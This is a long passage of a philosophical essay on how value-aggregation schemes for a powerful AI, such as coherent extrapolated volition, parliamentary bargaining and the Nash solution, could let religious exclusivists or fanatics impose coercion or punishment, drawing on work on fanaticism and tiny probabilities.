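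They call a rule k-fanatical if, whatever theories an agent starts with, adding some theories with a total credence of at most k can dictate the final ranking against all the others. A rule is "Pascalian" if it is k-fanatical for every k, however small. The term describes a way of combining views, not a person's attitude to tiny chances. They prove that the weighted sum is Pascalian. A trimmed mean resists groups of theories whose total credence is no more than the share it trims, but not larger groups, and the median resists every group below one half.

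They also prove that maximin, which chooses the option whose lowest score is highest, is Pascalian. Its choice depends only on the lowest score that any theory gives each option. In the 100-person example, suppose one believer counts the five souls as a loss under liberty instead of a gain under enforcement. Liberty is then worth 10 − 5V to her, and the lowest score under enforcement is −90. Maximin chooses enforcement once V exceeds 20, even if nobody else wants it.

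These theorems concern theories that compete within one agent, and a theory is not harmed when it loses. Szabo and colleagues also apply them to society by picturing an agent who acts for people who each support a theory. But they assume that all the scores are already on one scale, which is what the woman and her neighbours dispute. They also admit that avoiding fanaticism has the drawback that once a single theory has more than half the credence, the median depends on that theory alone, however high the stakes are according to the others.

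Among people, the harm falls on minorities. If 51 of the 100 were exclusivists, the middle value would be theirs, and the median would lead to enforcement however miserable the other 49 would be. Zero-to-one rescaling would lead to it too, by 51 to 49. Raw addition would at least count the misery, though a large enough V would still outweigh it. Of the rules considered here, only the coherence rule might protect the 49, and only if strong opposition can block an outcome.

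### Rival faiths

Many exclusivists would face opposition from exclusivists of other faiths. Suppose 10 of the 100 people follow faith A, 8 follow faith B and 82 follow neither. Enforcing either faith would convert five people and make everyone outside that faith miserable. Followers of each faith would count every conversion to the other as a soul lost.

If both groups value a soul at infinity, enforcing A is infinitely good for ten people and infinitely bad for eight. Infinity minus infinity has no defined value, so the AI can't use the sum to determine whether A, B or liberty is best. With a finite V, enforcing A gains 50V from its followers and loses 40V from the followers of B. Enforcing A still beats liberty if V exceeds 900, whereas without a rival faith V only had to exceed 180.

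Lexical priority gives a definite and alarming answer. Suppose the AI counts souls first, gives the two faiths' valuations equal weight and considers earthly goods only to break ties. Enforcing A scores 50 − 40 = 10, liberty scores zero and enforcing B scores −10. The AI would therefore enforce A, the larger faith, without considering the misery of the other 90 people. If each faith had nine followers, their scores would cancel and liberty would win on earthly goods. If one person then moved from B to A, the AI would enforce A on all 100, so both faiths would have an enormous incentive to recruit before the AI counted their followers.

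Zero-to-one rescaling makes liberty slightly safer than it was with only one faith. Each exclusivist rates liberty about halfway between her own faith's triumph and its rival's. Liberty therefore gets a full point from each of the 82 and half a point from each of the 18, for a total of 91. Enforcing A gets about 10 and enforcing B about 8. Liberty also wins under the median.

The coherence rule blocks the enforcement of either faith, because 90 people strongly oppose enforcing A and 92 strongly oppose enforcing B. Some of the firmest opposition to each comes from the other's followers. Yudkowsky expected hostile wishes to cancel, and gave Catholics and Protestants in Belfast as an example. Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, he says, so their wishes add up like the photons in a laser. But exclusivists' wishes can cancel without hatred. A Catholic and a Protestant may love the same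 neighbour equally and want him saved, but their wishes conflict because each wants him in a different church.

The two faiths could still unite against unbelief. If all 18 believers asked the AI to close a lecture hall where atheists speak, their wishes would add up. Under the coherence rule, the hall would stay open only if enough of the other 82 cared strongly about keeping it open.

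## Whether a small chance of hell is enough

So far the woman has either kept her belief in hell or lost it. But an AI that corrected her beliefs might show her strong evidence against hell and still leave her with a small credence in it, where credence is the probability a person gives to a claim. In this section, c stands for her credence in hell after extrapolation. If c is one in a million and she still wants her neighbours converted by force, she has become a Pascalian fanatic.

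### A credence that never reaches zero

In the 100-person example, each of the ten believers values the five extra souls at 5V. If they give hell a credence of c, the expected value of saving the five falls to 5cV for each believer, or 50cV in all. Enforcement still costs 9,000 units of earthly happiness, so an AI that adds up everyone's wishes will choose it once V exceeds 180/c. At one in a million, V must exceed 180 million. (This assumes that enforcement is sure to save the five if hell exists. If it would work only half the time, the threshold doubles.)

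A believer who counts every year of torment equally can easily reach such numbers. Suppose she thinks that sparing a neighbour one year of torment is worth 10 units, as much as liberty is worth to each person in the example. A hell that lasts 18 million years then reaches the threshold. If further evidence lowers her credence to one in a billion, a hell of 18 billion years reaches it. An eternal hell is longer than either, so evidence will protect her neighbours only if it lowers her credence to zero.

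Better reasoning probably can't reduce the probability of hell to zero. Many philosophers accept a principle called regularity, which says that a rational person gives zero probability only to contradictions. A better reasoner might find a contradiction in the doctrine of hell, for instance between eternal punishment and a good God, but to rule hell out she would have to be certain that her reasoning was sound. Sampson gives much the same reply to people who say that a good God would send nobody to hell.

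Regularity applies to the neighbours too. Extrapolation gives everyone the same information, so an atheist who now gives hell no chance at all might end up with the same c as the woman. If all 100 people then valued each soul at V, the five souls would count for 500cV, and enforcement would win once V exceeded 18/c. If c is one in a million, that threshold is 18 million, a tenth of what it was when only the believers worried. Correcting people's beliefs would therefore make enforcement easier to justify, but the justification would rest on extrapolated neighbours whom the real ones might not recognise.

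Nobody knows how small c would be. Sampson thinks the chance of hell is comparable to that of the disasters effective altruists already worry about. The estimates he lists for the next century range from one in ten for a catastrophe caused by AI to one in a billion for one caused by a stellar explosion. He argues that someone who ignores hell must also ignore every disaster that is no more likely and no worse. One commenter thought hell was far less likely than an asteroid strike, since we know that asteroids exist and have hit the Earth before. Another thought that the beliefs of "a bunch of apes" are evidence about ape psychology and little else. The dispute matters a great deal, but only to someone who ignores tiny chances or whose V has a limit.

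### When every act is infinitely good

If V is infinite, expected value doesn't favour enforcement over any other option, whatever the credence in hell. Because of the swamping effect, tossing a coin to decide whether to warn a neighbour has the same expected value as warning him. *Waging War on Pascal's Wager* (Hájek 2003) extends the point to every act. A man who ignores Pascal and goes for a beer still has some chance of ending his life as a believer, and so does a devil worshipper. Multiplying that chance by infinity gives infinity, so Pascal's premises could all be true without giving anyone a reason to prefer belief.

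If the AI leaves the neighbours alone, some of them may convert of their own accord, so the woman has to count their liberty as infinitely good too. She must also count it as infinitely good for the AI to spend its time playing chess. An AI that relied on these values would have no reason to choose or avoid enforcement.

This is poor protection, because any sensible believer still prefers the better chance of salvation. Philosophers have found several ways to justify that preference, and each of them brings back the problem. George Schlesinger proposes breaking ties by choosing the act that makes the prize most probable. If enforcement raises a neighbour's chance of heaven from one in a million to two in a million, this rule selects enforcement, whatever it does to the rest of the neighbour's life.

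Another approach uses John Conway's surreal numbers, which include many infinite numbers and let us do ordinary arithmetic with them. One of these is ω, which is greater than half of ω and less than ω + 1. If V is ω, enforcement scores 50cω − 8,000 in the example, which is greater than liberty's 1,000 for every ordinary positive c. The believer can also explain why a good missionary plan is better than a bad one.

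Surreal numbers give the neighbours one reply, since they include infinitesimals, which are greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary fraction. If c is 1/ω, then 50cω is 50, and enforcement comes out far worse. Hájek credits the idea to the philosopher Graham Oppy and gives a possible reason for such a credence. There may be infinitely many possible gods, and someone with no grounds for choosing among them might give each an equal, infinitesimal credence. But people have some evidence about the creeds that billions follow. The infinitesimal must also be small enough to offset the stakes. If c is 1/ω and V is ω × ω, their product is infinite again.

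Another repair measures a life by its long-run average, the limit of total value divided by elapsed time as time grows without bound. A neighbour who enjoys one unit a year in heaven forever has an average of one. Eighty years of liberty and eighty years of misery under enforcement both average zero if nothing follows them, so nothing the AI does to the neighbours on earth counts by this measure. Lexical priority has nearly the same effect, except that earthly goods can still break a tie. Under either approach, even an infinitesimal chance of hell outweighs any earthly good.

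Hájek thinks no such repair works for Pascal, who held that salvation was the best possible thing. If salvation is worth ω, something worth ω + 1 would be better, and something worth ω × ω would make salvation trivial by comparison. He sees no way to rank higher chances of salvation above lower ones while keeping salvation itself unbeatable. This is a serious objection to a defence of Pascal's theology, but it gives the neighbours little help, because the woman's argument only requires salvation to be much better than being left alone.

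### Gods who disagree

When c is very small, other remote possibilities are no longer negligible beside it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal’s Wager* mention a "perverse master", a god who punishes those who wager on him and rewards those who don't. A less contrived possibility for the woman to consider is a god who punishes coercion. Locke thought that forced worship adds to a person's sins, and many devout people have believed that God forbids it. An AI that takes her fear of hell seriously should take theirs seriously too.

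Suppose she gives credence d to a god who would damn all ten believers for having their neighbours forced, but would otherwise save them. Each believer must then weigh an expected loss of 10dV from enforcement against an expected gain of 5cV. If d is more than half of c, enforcement loses more souls than it saves in expectation, and a larger V only strengthens the case for liberty. If c is one in a million and d is four in ten million, enforcement still wins, but only once V exceeds 900 million instead of 180 million.

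Here, opposed gods would cancel out and leave the decision to depend on earthly goods only if d were exactly half of c. An AI that had weighed all the evidence would be unlikely to arrive at that exact ratio, so the decision would still depend on the unlimited stakes, though they might favour liberty.

The philosopher Pruss does a similar calculation with infinite numbers. He gives Christianity and Islam a probability of 10 per cent each and atheism 80 per cent, then makes up chances of salvation. A practising Christian gets a 16 per cent chance of heaven and a 4 per cent chance of hell, a Muslim 15 and 5, and a person with no religion 8 and 12. Christianity comes first because Pruss assumes that Christians are more likely to be saved if Islam is true than Muslims are if Christianity is true. He notes that this reasoning favours exclusivist religions.

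That should worry anyone who hopes a mild theology will outweigh a severe one in the same mind. If universalism is true, force makes no difference to who is saved, so that possibility doesn't affect the comparison, however probable it is. The woman might finish her extrapolation 99 per cent sure that everyone is saved, with one chance in a million that her old creed was right. Unless the possibility of some other god outweighs it, her choice about force would still depend on that one-in-a-million chance.

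Pruss sets aside gods who damn everyone except atheists, because there is hardly any evidence for them. He says that adding one with a probability of, say, one in a thousand wouldn't matter much. That is reasonable while Christianity and Islam each have a probability of 10 per cent. But if extrapolation had reduced both to one in a million, a god with a probability of one in a thousand would outweigh them and decide the outcome. The more extrapolation corrects people's beliefs, the more the decision depends on doctrines that nobody has studied.

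Religions may also differ in their stakes. Sampson compares two lottery tickets for infinite bliss, one with a one-in-three chance of winning and one with a one-in-10,000 chance. Nobody would be indifferent between them, so he concludes that when religions offer equal prizes, we should put most of our resources behind the likeliest. A commenter replied that it is easy to invent a religion with larger stakes, such as one in which every adverse judgement sends infinitely many people to hell, all of them altered to feel more pain. That religion is almost certainly false, but if larger stakes always outweigh smaller chances, it should take precedence over Christianity and Islam. If an exclusivist reasoned this way, her extrapolated self might abandon her creed for an invented one.

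She might prefer the AI to find out more before it forced anyone into any faith, but that research might never end. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes descendants of ours who are nearly certain that nobody can achieve an infinite payoff, and who must divide their resources between building a finite utopia and looking for an infinite payoff anyway. If they value any chance of an infinite payoff above every finite good, they will spend almost everything on the search, even as they grow surer that it is hopeless. The woman's neighbours would be better off under an AI that studied hell forever than under one that forced them to worship, but they would get little of what they wanted from it. Unless the AI could keep people alive in the meantime, she would fear for everyone who died before it finished.

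### Whether a rational person would gamble on tiny chances

One reply is that a rational person would refuse to let such small chances rule her life. Beckstead and Thomas show that it is hard to refuse consistently. They devised the trades described earlier that end in almost certain death, and they point out that the same problem arises for suffering. Suppose the woman must choose between a year of torment for certain and a 99.9 per cent chance of ten years. The single year seems clearly better. A 99.9 per cent chance of ten years also seems better than a 99.8 per cent chance of a hundred. After 50,000 comparisons like these, a year of certain torment comes out better than 10<sup>50,000</sup> years of torment with a probability of less than one in 10<sup>21</sup>.

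She can accept that conclusion, which Beckstead and Thomas call "recklessness" and which is nearly the same as Pascalian fanaticism. She can reject one of the comparisons and say that at some point a tiny reduction in probability matters more than any increase in the length of the torment, which they call "timidity". Or she can deny transitivity, which says that an option better than B must also beat everything that is worse than B. They say little about that option, but it would be awkward for an AI, which might find that each of three policies was worse than one of the others.

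The usual way to be timid is to cap V at some limit B. In the example, liberty is then safe when c is below 180/B. A limit of a million units protects the neighbours when her credence is below about one in 5,600. Beckstead and Thomas find such limits less plausible for suffering than for happiness. Perhaps extra years of happy life eventually add very little, but another year of torment doesn't seem to hurt less because many others came before it.

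A limit on the woman's horror also leads to strange choices. Suppose she must choose which of two coins will decide a neighbour's fate, a case that reverses one of theirs. With the first coin, heads means ten billion years of torment and tails means an hour of joy. With the second, heads means 10<sup>80</sup> years of torment and tails means an hour and one second of joy. If her horror has almost reached its limit by ten billion years, she will choose the second coin for the extra second of joy.

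Her distance from the limit may also depend on things she can't affect. Suppose the limit applies to all suffering, past, present and future. If she thinks hell already holds billions of people, one more would add almost nothing, so she would make little effort to save her neighbour. If she then learned that hell had always been empty, his fate would matter a great deal. It is hard to see why the fate of strangers who died long ago should determine how hard she tries to save him.

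Timid people still favor some long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out that the records of a happy past are forged. If value has an upper limit and the past really was happy, the world is already close to that limit, and helping everyone alive adds almost nothing. The utopians might therefore do better to help a few people in a way that works only if the records are forged.

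If the woman instead treats any probability below some threshold as zero, the result depends on how finely she divides the possibilities. Suppose she gives hell a probability of one in a thousand and can imagine a million equally likely versions of it, differing in heat and duration. Each version then has a probability of one in a billion. With a threshold of one in a million, she ignores hell completely if she considers the versions separately, but counts its full probability if she considers them together.

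Beckstead and Thomas fix this by grouping together the most extreme outcomes at each end and using them only to break ties. But they object that if the threshold is 0.00001, a 0.000011 chance of a large enough V can still outweigh any certain good. The neighbours' freedom could depend on whether the AI put her credence just above or just below the threshold.

Recklessness has problems too. The St Petersburg gamble offers a one-in-two chance of 2 units, a one-in-four chance of 4, a one-in-eight chance of 8, and so on forever. Each possible prize adds one unit to the expected value, which is therefore infinite, although every prize is finite. A reckless person prefers the gamble to any prize it can give, so whatever she wins, she will want to swap it for another turn. Recklessness about finite stakes also leads to obsession with infinite ones. Someone who prefers a one-in-a-billion chance of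 a long enough finite life to a guaranteed century of life must prefer the same chance of endless life even more, because endless life is better.

Wilkinson accepts all this because he thinks the alternatives are worse. He distrusts our reluctance to gamble on tiny chances, because people handle small probabilities badly. Jurors in one experiment were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a one-in-a-million chance. That is good evidence that people are insensitive to differences between small probabilities, but it doesn't show that they give small probabilities too little weight.

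He also argues that people who reject fanaticism must often decline to prefer a long shot even though they already know they would prefer it if they learned more. Extrapolation is based on what people would want if they knew more, so its results seem likely to agree with his view.

But Wilkinson's thesis is about which option is better. A believer who treats the ban on coercion as a limit on her own conduct can agree with him and still refuse to force anyone. Recklessness endangers her neighbours only if she is willing to force them when the expected gain is large enough.

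Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, points out that people rarely face a choice between a certainty and a tiny chance. A voter's candidate usually has a moderate chance of winning, which one vote changes very slightly. Similarly, a believer might be certain that hell exists, give her neighbour even odds of avoiding it, and think that closing the shrine across the road would improve those odds by one in a million. The problem of tiny chances therefore also arises for people who have no doubt about hell.

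In such cases, an opponent of fanaticism would want to say that a large enough certain benefit always outweighs a small enough change in probability, however good or bad the outcomes. A series of trades shows the problem with this principle. Suppose one percentage point counts as a small enough change, and a man who is certain to go to heaven gives up one point of that probability for a large, guaranteed improvement in his earthly life. After 100 such trades, each worth making according to the principle, he has 100 improvements but is certain to go to hell, so he is worse off than when he started.

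Tarsney proves that the common-sense principle is inconsistent with the combination of three others: that preferences are not circular, that a better outcome for certain is preferable to a worse one for certain, and that any outcome could be better or worse. He adds that limits on value and rules for ignoring extreme outcomes do not reliably prevent fanaticism when probabilities are moderate.

He does not conclude that everyone must be a fanatic. His argument for a weak form of fanaticism needs more contentious premises, including that a rational person can always rank any two options. He suggests that people who dislike fanaticism should allow gaps in their preferences, so that a person may prefer neither the long shot nor the safe option without considering them equally good. If the woman's extrapolated self had such a gap between liberty and enforcement, the AI would find no wish for enforcement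 in her, but also no objection to it, which matters under a rule that relies on detecting objections.

### What people would want after thinking about it

The woman has probably never asked herself what a one-in-a-billion chance of hell should mean for her neighbours. Extrapolation would develop her attitude to such chances as well as her beliefs. If she thought longer, she might come to accept Wilkinson's arguments. Or she might decide that any argument for making her neighbours miserable over so small a chance must contain a mistake, even if she couldn't find it.

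The kind of person she wants to be matters too. She may want to be someone who would never give up on a soul while there was any hope, or someone who would not sacrifice the people in front of her for a remote possibility. The philosophers who have studied the question most closely still disagree, and Beckstead and Thomas find every answer deeply unpalatable. If extrapolated people disagreed too, or if the AI could not predict which view a person would reach, Yudkowsky would call this "spread", and the AI would not act on the result.

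She might also remain unsure, and that turns out to be risky. Beckstead and Thomas consider a person who divides her confidence among several theories of value, each with its own measure of utility u<sub>1</sub>, u<sub>2</sub> and so on. Suppose she applies expected utility theory to her doubts about values, as she does to her doubts about facts. Suppose too that she never goes against an option that all her theories favour. A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi then implies that her own utility is a weighted sum:

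u = α<sub>1</sub>u<sub>1</sub> + α<sub>2</sub>u<sub>2</sub> + … + α<sub>n</sub>u<sub>n</sub>

Because every weight α is greater than zero, the sum has no upper limit if even one of the theories has none, and she must then be reckless however little she believes that theory. She can avoid this by acting only on the theory she finds most convincing, or by taking the median of the theories' verdicts. Reflective people would therefore have to decide both whether to accept fanaticism and how to treat their doubts about it.

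If the AI simply added up people's wishes, fanaticism could prevail even if nearly everyone rejected it. If just one of the 100 people had unlimited concern for souls, that would be enough once V exceeded 1,980/c, which is about two billion if c is one in a million. If rules limited each person's influence, the outcome would depend on what most people came to think.

The AI also needs its own way of handling tiny chances. It can't be certain what people would want, so it might assign a one-in-a-million chance that extrapolated humanity would put salvation above everything else. If it multiplied that chance by the stakes, it could enforce a religion based on wishes that people almost certainly would not have. Yudkowsky's rule avoids this by having the AI act only on wishes that are clear and widely shared. In the same spirit, we might let extrapolated people choose how the AI handles tiny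 chances as well. But the programmers would have to give it an initial way of handling them so that it could work out what those people would choose.

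## What bargaining gives to people who want to impose their faith

Bargaining seems to combine people's wishes without letting one person's enormous stakes decide everything. Each person gives up things she cares less about to get what she wants most, and can refuse any deal that is worse for her than no deal. What the woman can get therefore depends on what would happen without a deal.

### A parliament of delegates

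Arbital describes a version of CEV based on a "parliamentary model", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2009 for someone unsure which moral theory is true. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is, and the delegates bargain and vote on what the person should do. In parliamentary CEV, the delegates represent people instead of theories. Each delegate knows what one living person would want after extrapolation and tries to get as much of it as possible.

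If the option with the most votes simply won, 51 exclusivists among 100 people could impose their faith without offering the other 49 anything. The model avoids this by having the delegates believe that a lottery will settle the vote, so that an option with 30 per cent of the votes has a 30 per cent chance of winning. Newberry and Ord (2021) call this proportional chances voting and base their version of the model on it in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. No lottery takes place, and the parliament adopts whatever gets the most votes, but a majority that believes in the lottery has a reason to make concessions to everyone else.

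If the delegates can't agree, each votes for the future that the person they represent likes best and expects the lottery to pick one of those votes. This is the random-dictator baseline, in which one randomly chosen person decides everything. On a street of ten people, the woman would have a one-in-ten chance of deciding for all of them, and her delegate would reject any deal she would like less than that chance.

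### Fanatics who want heretics to suffer

Thomas Cederborg's LessWrong post *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023) describes what this baseline could give to people who want others to suffer. He imagines a tiny number of fanatics who regard everyone else as a heretic and think an AI ought to hurt heretics as much as it can. This is their sincere moral view, much like the view that heretics deserve eternal torture in hell, and not a bluff to get a better deal.

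If the talks failed, the fanatics' delegates would vote for the maximum punishment. The heretics' delegates believe the lottery might pick one of those votes, and a clever AI could invent punishments so terrible that even a small chance of them is worse than a certain but lesser punishment. The fanatics also prefer the certain lesser punishment to a small chance of the maximum. Nearly everyone therefore votes for the lesser punishment, and the AI carries it out.

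The lesser punishment can be almost anything, provided the AI can devise a far worse one. In Cederborg's example, the AI creates 10<sup>15</sup> minds for each heretic, designs them so that the heretic will care about them as much as possible, and torments them for 10<sup>15</sup> years.

Suppose one of 100 people is a fanatic, and the other 99 would all leave one another in peace. Each heretic values being left in peace at 1 unit and the maximum punishment at −10,000. Without a deal, a heretic's delegate expects 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 10,000, or −99.01. He will therefore accept any certain punishment of up to 99 units to avoid a danger that does not exist. In a vote on whether to leave people in peace, the fanatic would lose 99 to one.

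Cederborg's argument depends on the assumption that fanatics would accept a lesser punishment in place of the lottery. If a fanatic enjoyed each unit of a heretic's misery exactly as much as the heretic hated it, no lesser punishment could be better than the lottery for both of them. The assumption is plausible if fanatics care more about punishing every heretic than about how severe the punishment is.

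In the discussion under the post, he gave a variation that comes closer to forced conversion. Half of the heretics would convert as part of a deal, and half would not. The fanatics agree to spare those who convert if their delegates vote to punish the rest. Those delegates accept because the deal is the only sure way for the heretics they represent to escape the maximum punishment. These heretics convert under threat, and the AI can cite their own delegates' votes for the deal.

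### One per cent and a hell

Yudkowsky accepted Cederborg's objection in a note he added to Arbital in 2023. He uses the word "spoilants" for people who genuinely prefer the opposite of what others want. Such people gain power over a bargain if the same resources can make others far more miserable than happy. Suppose that 1 per cent of people would like to create a hell for everyone but themselves. On a scale where an empty future is worth 0 and heaven is worth 1, let hell be worth −100. Without a deal, everyone else has a 99 per cent chance of heaven and a 1 per cent chance of hell:

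0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01

An empty future is slightly better than that, so the other 99 per cent would let the spoilants use all the universe's resources as they liked in return for not building hell.

These numbers are close to a threshold. If spoilants make up a fraction q of the population, the others will accept an empty future only if hell is more than (1 − q)/q times as bad as heaven is good. The threshold is 99 times if spoilants are 1 per cent of the population, and about a million times if they are one person in a million. The majority can still lose a great deal below it. With 1 per cent spoilants and a hell 50 times as bad as heaven is good, the other 99 per cent expect only 0.49 of heaven's value without a deal, and would give up as much as half of the future to avoid the lottery.

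Everyone else may not have to give up as much as they would be willing to. The spoilants have a 1 per cent chance of building hell, so they will accept any share of the future that they value at least as highly as that chance. If hell is worth twice as much to them as owning the whole future, 2 per cent is enough. If it is worth 100 times as much, they need all of it. Cederborg makes the same point with a man who would give up his wish to punish everyone in return for, say, more influence over distant galaxies, and who gets more the more hateful he is.

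Yudkowsky agrees that this is "more-than-sufficient reason" not to start from a random dictator. He says that anyone who can't reliably see the problem, possibly including himself, isn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV. He adds that ordinary humans probably shouldn't try to implement it anyway. He doesn't say what baseline to use instead of the random dictator.

### A say over wishes that concern you

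Cederborg traces the problem to a more general cause than the lottery. A parliamentary AI adopts other people's wishes about an ordinary person, whom he calls Steve, and Steve has no real influence over which wishes it adopts because billions of others outvote him. Cederborg suggests that the AI should take a wish about Steve into account only if the wish expresses concern for Steve's well-being or Steve would approve of the AI doing so. The same rule would apply to wishes about everyone else.

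The fanatics' wish to hurt Steve fails both tests. Their delegates can no longer vote for the maximum punishment, so Steve's delegate has no reason to accept a lesser one. The rule would also protect the worshippers at the shrine across the road against the man who wants it closed for God's sake rather than theirs.

But the woman's wish passes the first test, because she wants her neighbours converted for their own good. The rule would stop people who hate unbelievers, but not a believer who would use force out of love for them. If the AI required approval in every case, her neighbours could stop her, but an adult son could also stop the AI from considering his mother's wish that he give up drinking. The AI would also have to know whether approval must come from the neighbour as he is now or from his extrapolated self, who might believe in hell. Cederborg considers this kind of influence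 necessary but far from sufficient, so these gaps don't refute him.

One commenter objected that CEV should make threats fail, so that nobody gains by trying to harm others. That would be a good answer to people who threaten harm as a tactic, but Cederborg's fanatics want the punishment for its own sake and would vote for it even if nobody offered them anything. The commenter also suggested letting people erase all knowledge of themselves from others' minds, and ruling out any future that includes someone without their consent. Cederborg replied that the fanatics object to unpunished heretics in general, so forgetting particular ones would not satisfy them.

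The argument also depends on the maximum punishment being much worse than the lesser one. If a heretic would find the lesser punishment nearly as horrifying as the maximum, a small chance of the maximum will not frighten his delegate into accepting the lesser one. Cederborg concedes this but expects a large gap between the two, because a heretic has to be able to comprehend everything in the lesser punishment, whereas an AI could use all its ingenuity to devise the maximum.

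Another commenter would exclude fanatics. He wrote that leaving people out usually makes it harder to agree on an AI's goals, but that fanatics are unpopular enough to exclude safely. He also guessed that nobody would still want eternal torture for others after extrapolation. Cederborg answered that in any group, religious or not, the parliament gives extra influence to whoever is most determined to hurt others. If extrapolation left nobody wanting to hurt others, nobody would gain that influence, so the two disagree mainly about what people would want after extrapolation.

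### One man's veto

In January 2025, Cederborg extended his criticism in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*. He argues that several proposals are variations on an AI that does what a group wants, and that they share a problem inherent in that idea. A design by the researcher known as davidad, which came up in the discussion, has no random dictator. The delegates may choose only futures that are Pareto improvements on a world without the AI, meaning better for someone and worse for nobody. A hell for heretics is worse for the heretics, so the fanatics can't use it in the bargaining.

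Cederborg objects that there may be no such futures. He imagines a man, Bob, who thinks that any AI powerful enough to punish heretics has a duty to do so and is unethical if it doesn't. Bob would rather have no AI than let an unethical one decide the fate of the world, however much it gave him. An AI that punishes heretics would leave at least one of them worse off than having no AI, while one that doesn't would leave Bob worse off. Bob and a single heretic are therefore enough to rule out every improvement, even in a population of billions.

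A commenter argued that people like this could strike a deal. For example, nine heretics and one fanatic might have a machine that can make 20 cakes. The fanatic likes cake but dislikes heretics getting any, so each cake a heretic gets cancels out one of his own. If he gets eleven cakes and each heretic gets one, he is two cakes better off and everyone gains, though the division is unfair. Bob rejects such deals because no number of cakes can make up for an unethical AI. The commenter described this as giving such an AI a value of minus infinity, although to veto it, Bob only needs to rank it below having no AI.

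The commenter doubted that Bob's view would survive extrapolation, because heretics already go unpunished in the world without an AI and Bob puts up with that. Cederborg replied that Bob cares about who determines the fate of the world, and that without the AI no unethical power determines it. The commenter then suggested an AI that could not punish heretics and so could have no duty to. Cederborg answered that Bob would see building such an AI as another way of letting heretics off. The commenter eventually estimated a 20 per cent chance that views like Bob's would rule out every improvement. Neither had evidence about real people, but Cederborg needs only one person like Bob among billions.

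Bob's veto does not impose his faith on anyone. The heretics stay as they are, though they lose whatever cures and comforts an AI might have brought. The woman thinks her neighbours will go to hell without the AI, so she could accept any AI that left their prospects of salvation no worse. But if salvation has lexical priority for her, she would veto an AI that ended all disease but whose comforts made people even slightly less likely to turn to God.

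### What believers who want to save souls would accept

A parliament with a random-dictator baseline treats the ten believers in the 100-person example differently from the fanatics. Suppose a believer who became dictator would choose enforcement and save five extra souls, while any of the other 90 people would choose liberty. The believers' 10 per cent chance of dictatorship is worth half a soul to them. Each of the other 90 has a 90 per cent chance of 10 units and a 10 per cent chance of −90, for an expected value of zero.

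Suppose the delegates could also agree to leave everyone at liberty but give missionaries free access to the 90, who may still refuse to convert. The believers expect this to win one soul, and each of the 90 loses 1 unit from the nuisance of the visits.

| | Extra souls expected | Value to each of the 90 |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0.5 | 0 |
| Liberty without missionaries | 0 | 10 |
| Liberty with missionaries | 1 | 9 |
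| Enforcement | 5 | −90 |

Both sides prefer liberty with missionaries to no deal. The believers would reject liberty without missionaries, since they expect it to save fewer souls than their chance at dictatorship would. If salvation has lexical priority for them, no amount of earthly goods could change their minds.

The same priority would lead believers to give up all their earthly goods, 10 units each or 100 in all, for a slightly better chance of saving someone. The missionaries make the 90 people worse off by 90 units in total. If the believers' goods are worth as much to the 90 as to the believers, each of the 90 would end up with about 10.1 units after receiving them, slightly more than under liberty without missionaries. Believers who want to save souls would therefore give up goods to be allowed to talk to heretics, whereas fanatics who want to punish heretics demand compensation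 for leaving them alone.

Persuasion also does much less harm than force in this example. The 90 people lose 90 units per soul through persuasion, but 9,000 units for five souls, or 1,800 per soul, through enforcement. Believers who had to compensate them for these losses would choose enforcement only after running out of people they could persuade with less harm per soul.

But believers who cared only about souls would ask for more than missionaries. The 90 would accept any deal worth more than zero to them, so the believers could also ask for a one-in-eleven chance of enforcement. That would leave the 90 no better off than without a deal, while the believers would expect to save about 1.4 souls.

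Believers who think coercion is wrong have a weaker bargaining position. As dictators they would only send missionaries, so the 90 would expect 9.9 units without a deal. To get missionaries for certain, the believers would have to give up at least 81 of their 100 units. The random-dictator baseline therefore rewards willingness to use force, even when people hate nobody and make no threats.

### Why the size of V drops out

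The baseline rules out some deals but doesn't say which of the others people will reach. The standard answer in bargaining theory is the Nash solution, named after the mathematician John Nash. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply it to a person torn between moral theories. If u<sub>i</sub> is the value of a deal to party i, d<sub>i</sub> is what that party gets without a deal and p<sub>i</sub> is its weight, the solution is the deal that maximises

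(u<sub>1</sub> − d<sub>1</sub>)<sup>p<sub>1</sub></sup> × (u<sub>2</sub> − d<sub>2</sub>)<sup>p<sub>2</sub></sup> × …

In the example, the believers have a weight of 0.1 and the 90 have a weight of 0.9. With missionaries, the believers gain half a soul over the baseline, worth 0.5V, and each of the 90 gains 9 units. The product is (0.5V)<sup>0.1</sup> × 9<sup>0.9</sup>, or about 6.7 × V<sup>0.1</sup>. Adding a 1 per cent chance of enforcement lowers it to about 6.1 × V<sup>0.1</sup>. Every deal's score is multiplied by the same V<sup>0.1</sup>, so the Nash solution is missionaries without force, however large V is.

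The result is less reassuring without the missionaries. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that if there are only two options, and the baseline gives each party its worst outcome, then under the Nash solution each party gets its favourite with a probability equal to its weight, so the believers would get a 10 per cent chance of enforcement. The random-dictator baseline gives the same answer, because the parties have nothing to trade. The Nash solution also depends only on each person's expected value, so certain enforcement against nine of the 90, chosen by lot, would score just as well. The neighbours' safety depends on finding a compromise as well as on ignoring V.

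V still matters relative to the woman's other wishes, because the more she values souls compared with her earthly goods, the more of those goods she will give up for missionaries. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate this kind of trade with Jenny, who must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a million dollars to homeless people or to preventing human extinction. She is divided equally between two moral theories, one that puts most weight on the money and one that puts most weight on the killing. If she settles both choices together, she follows each theory on the choice it weights more heavily, so she lets two die and funds the prevention of extinction. If she settles them separately, she tosses a coin for each under the Nash solution.

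An AI that settled religion separately from everything else would likewise leave the believers with nothing to trade. The outcome of the Nash solution therefore depends on which questions are bargained over together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this against it, because nobody can bargain over every question at once and there is no uniquely correct way to divide the questions up.

The method also requires each party to have a finite utility for every option. If V is infinite, every deal that saves more than half a soul in expectation has the same infinite product because of the swamping effect. The AI would also have to assign a finite V to believers who give salvation lexical priority, as it would under addition. The distortion is smaller under bargaining because the exact size of V barely affects the deal.

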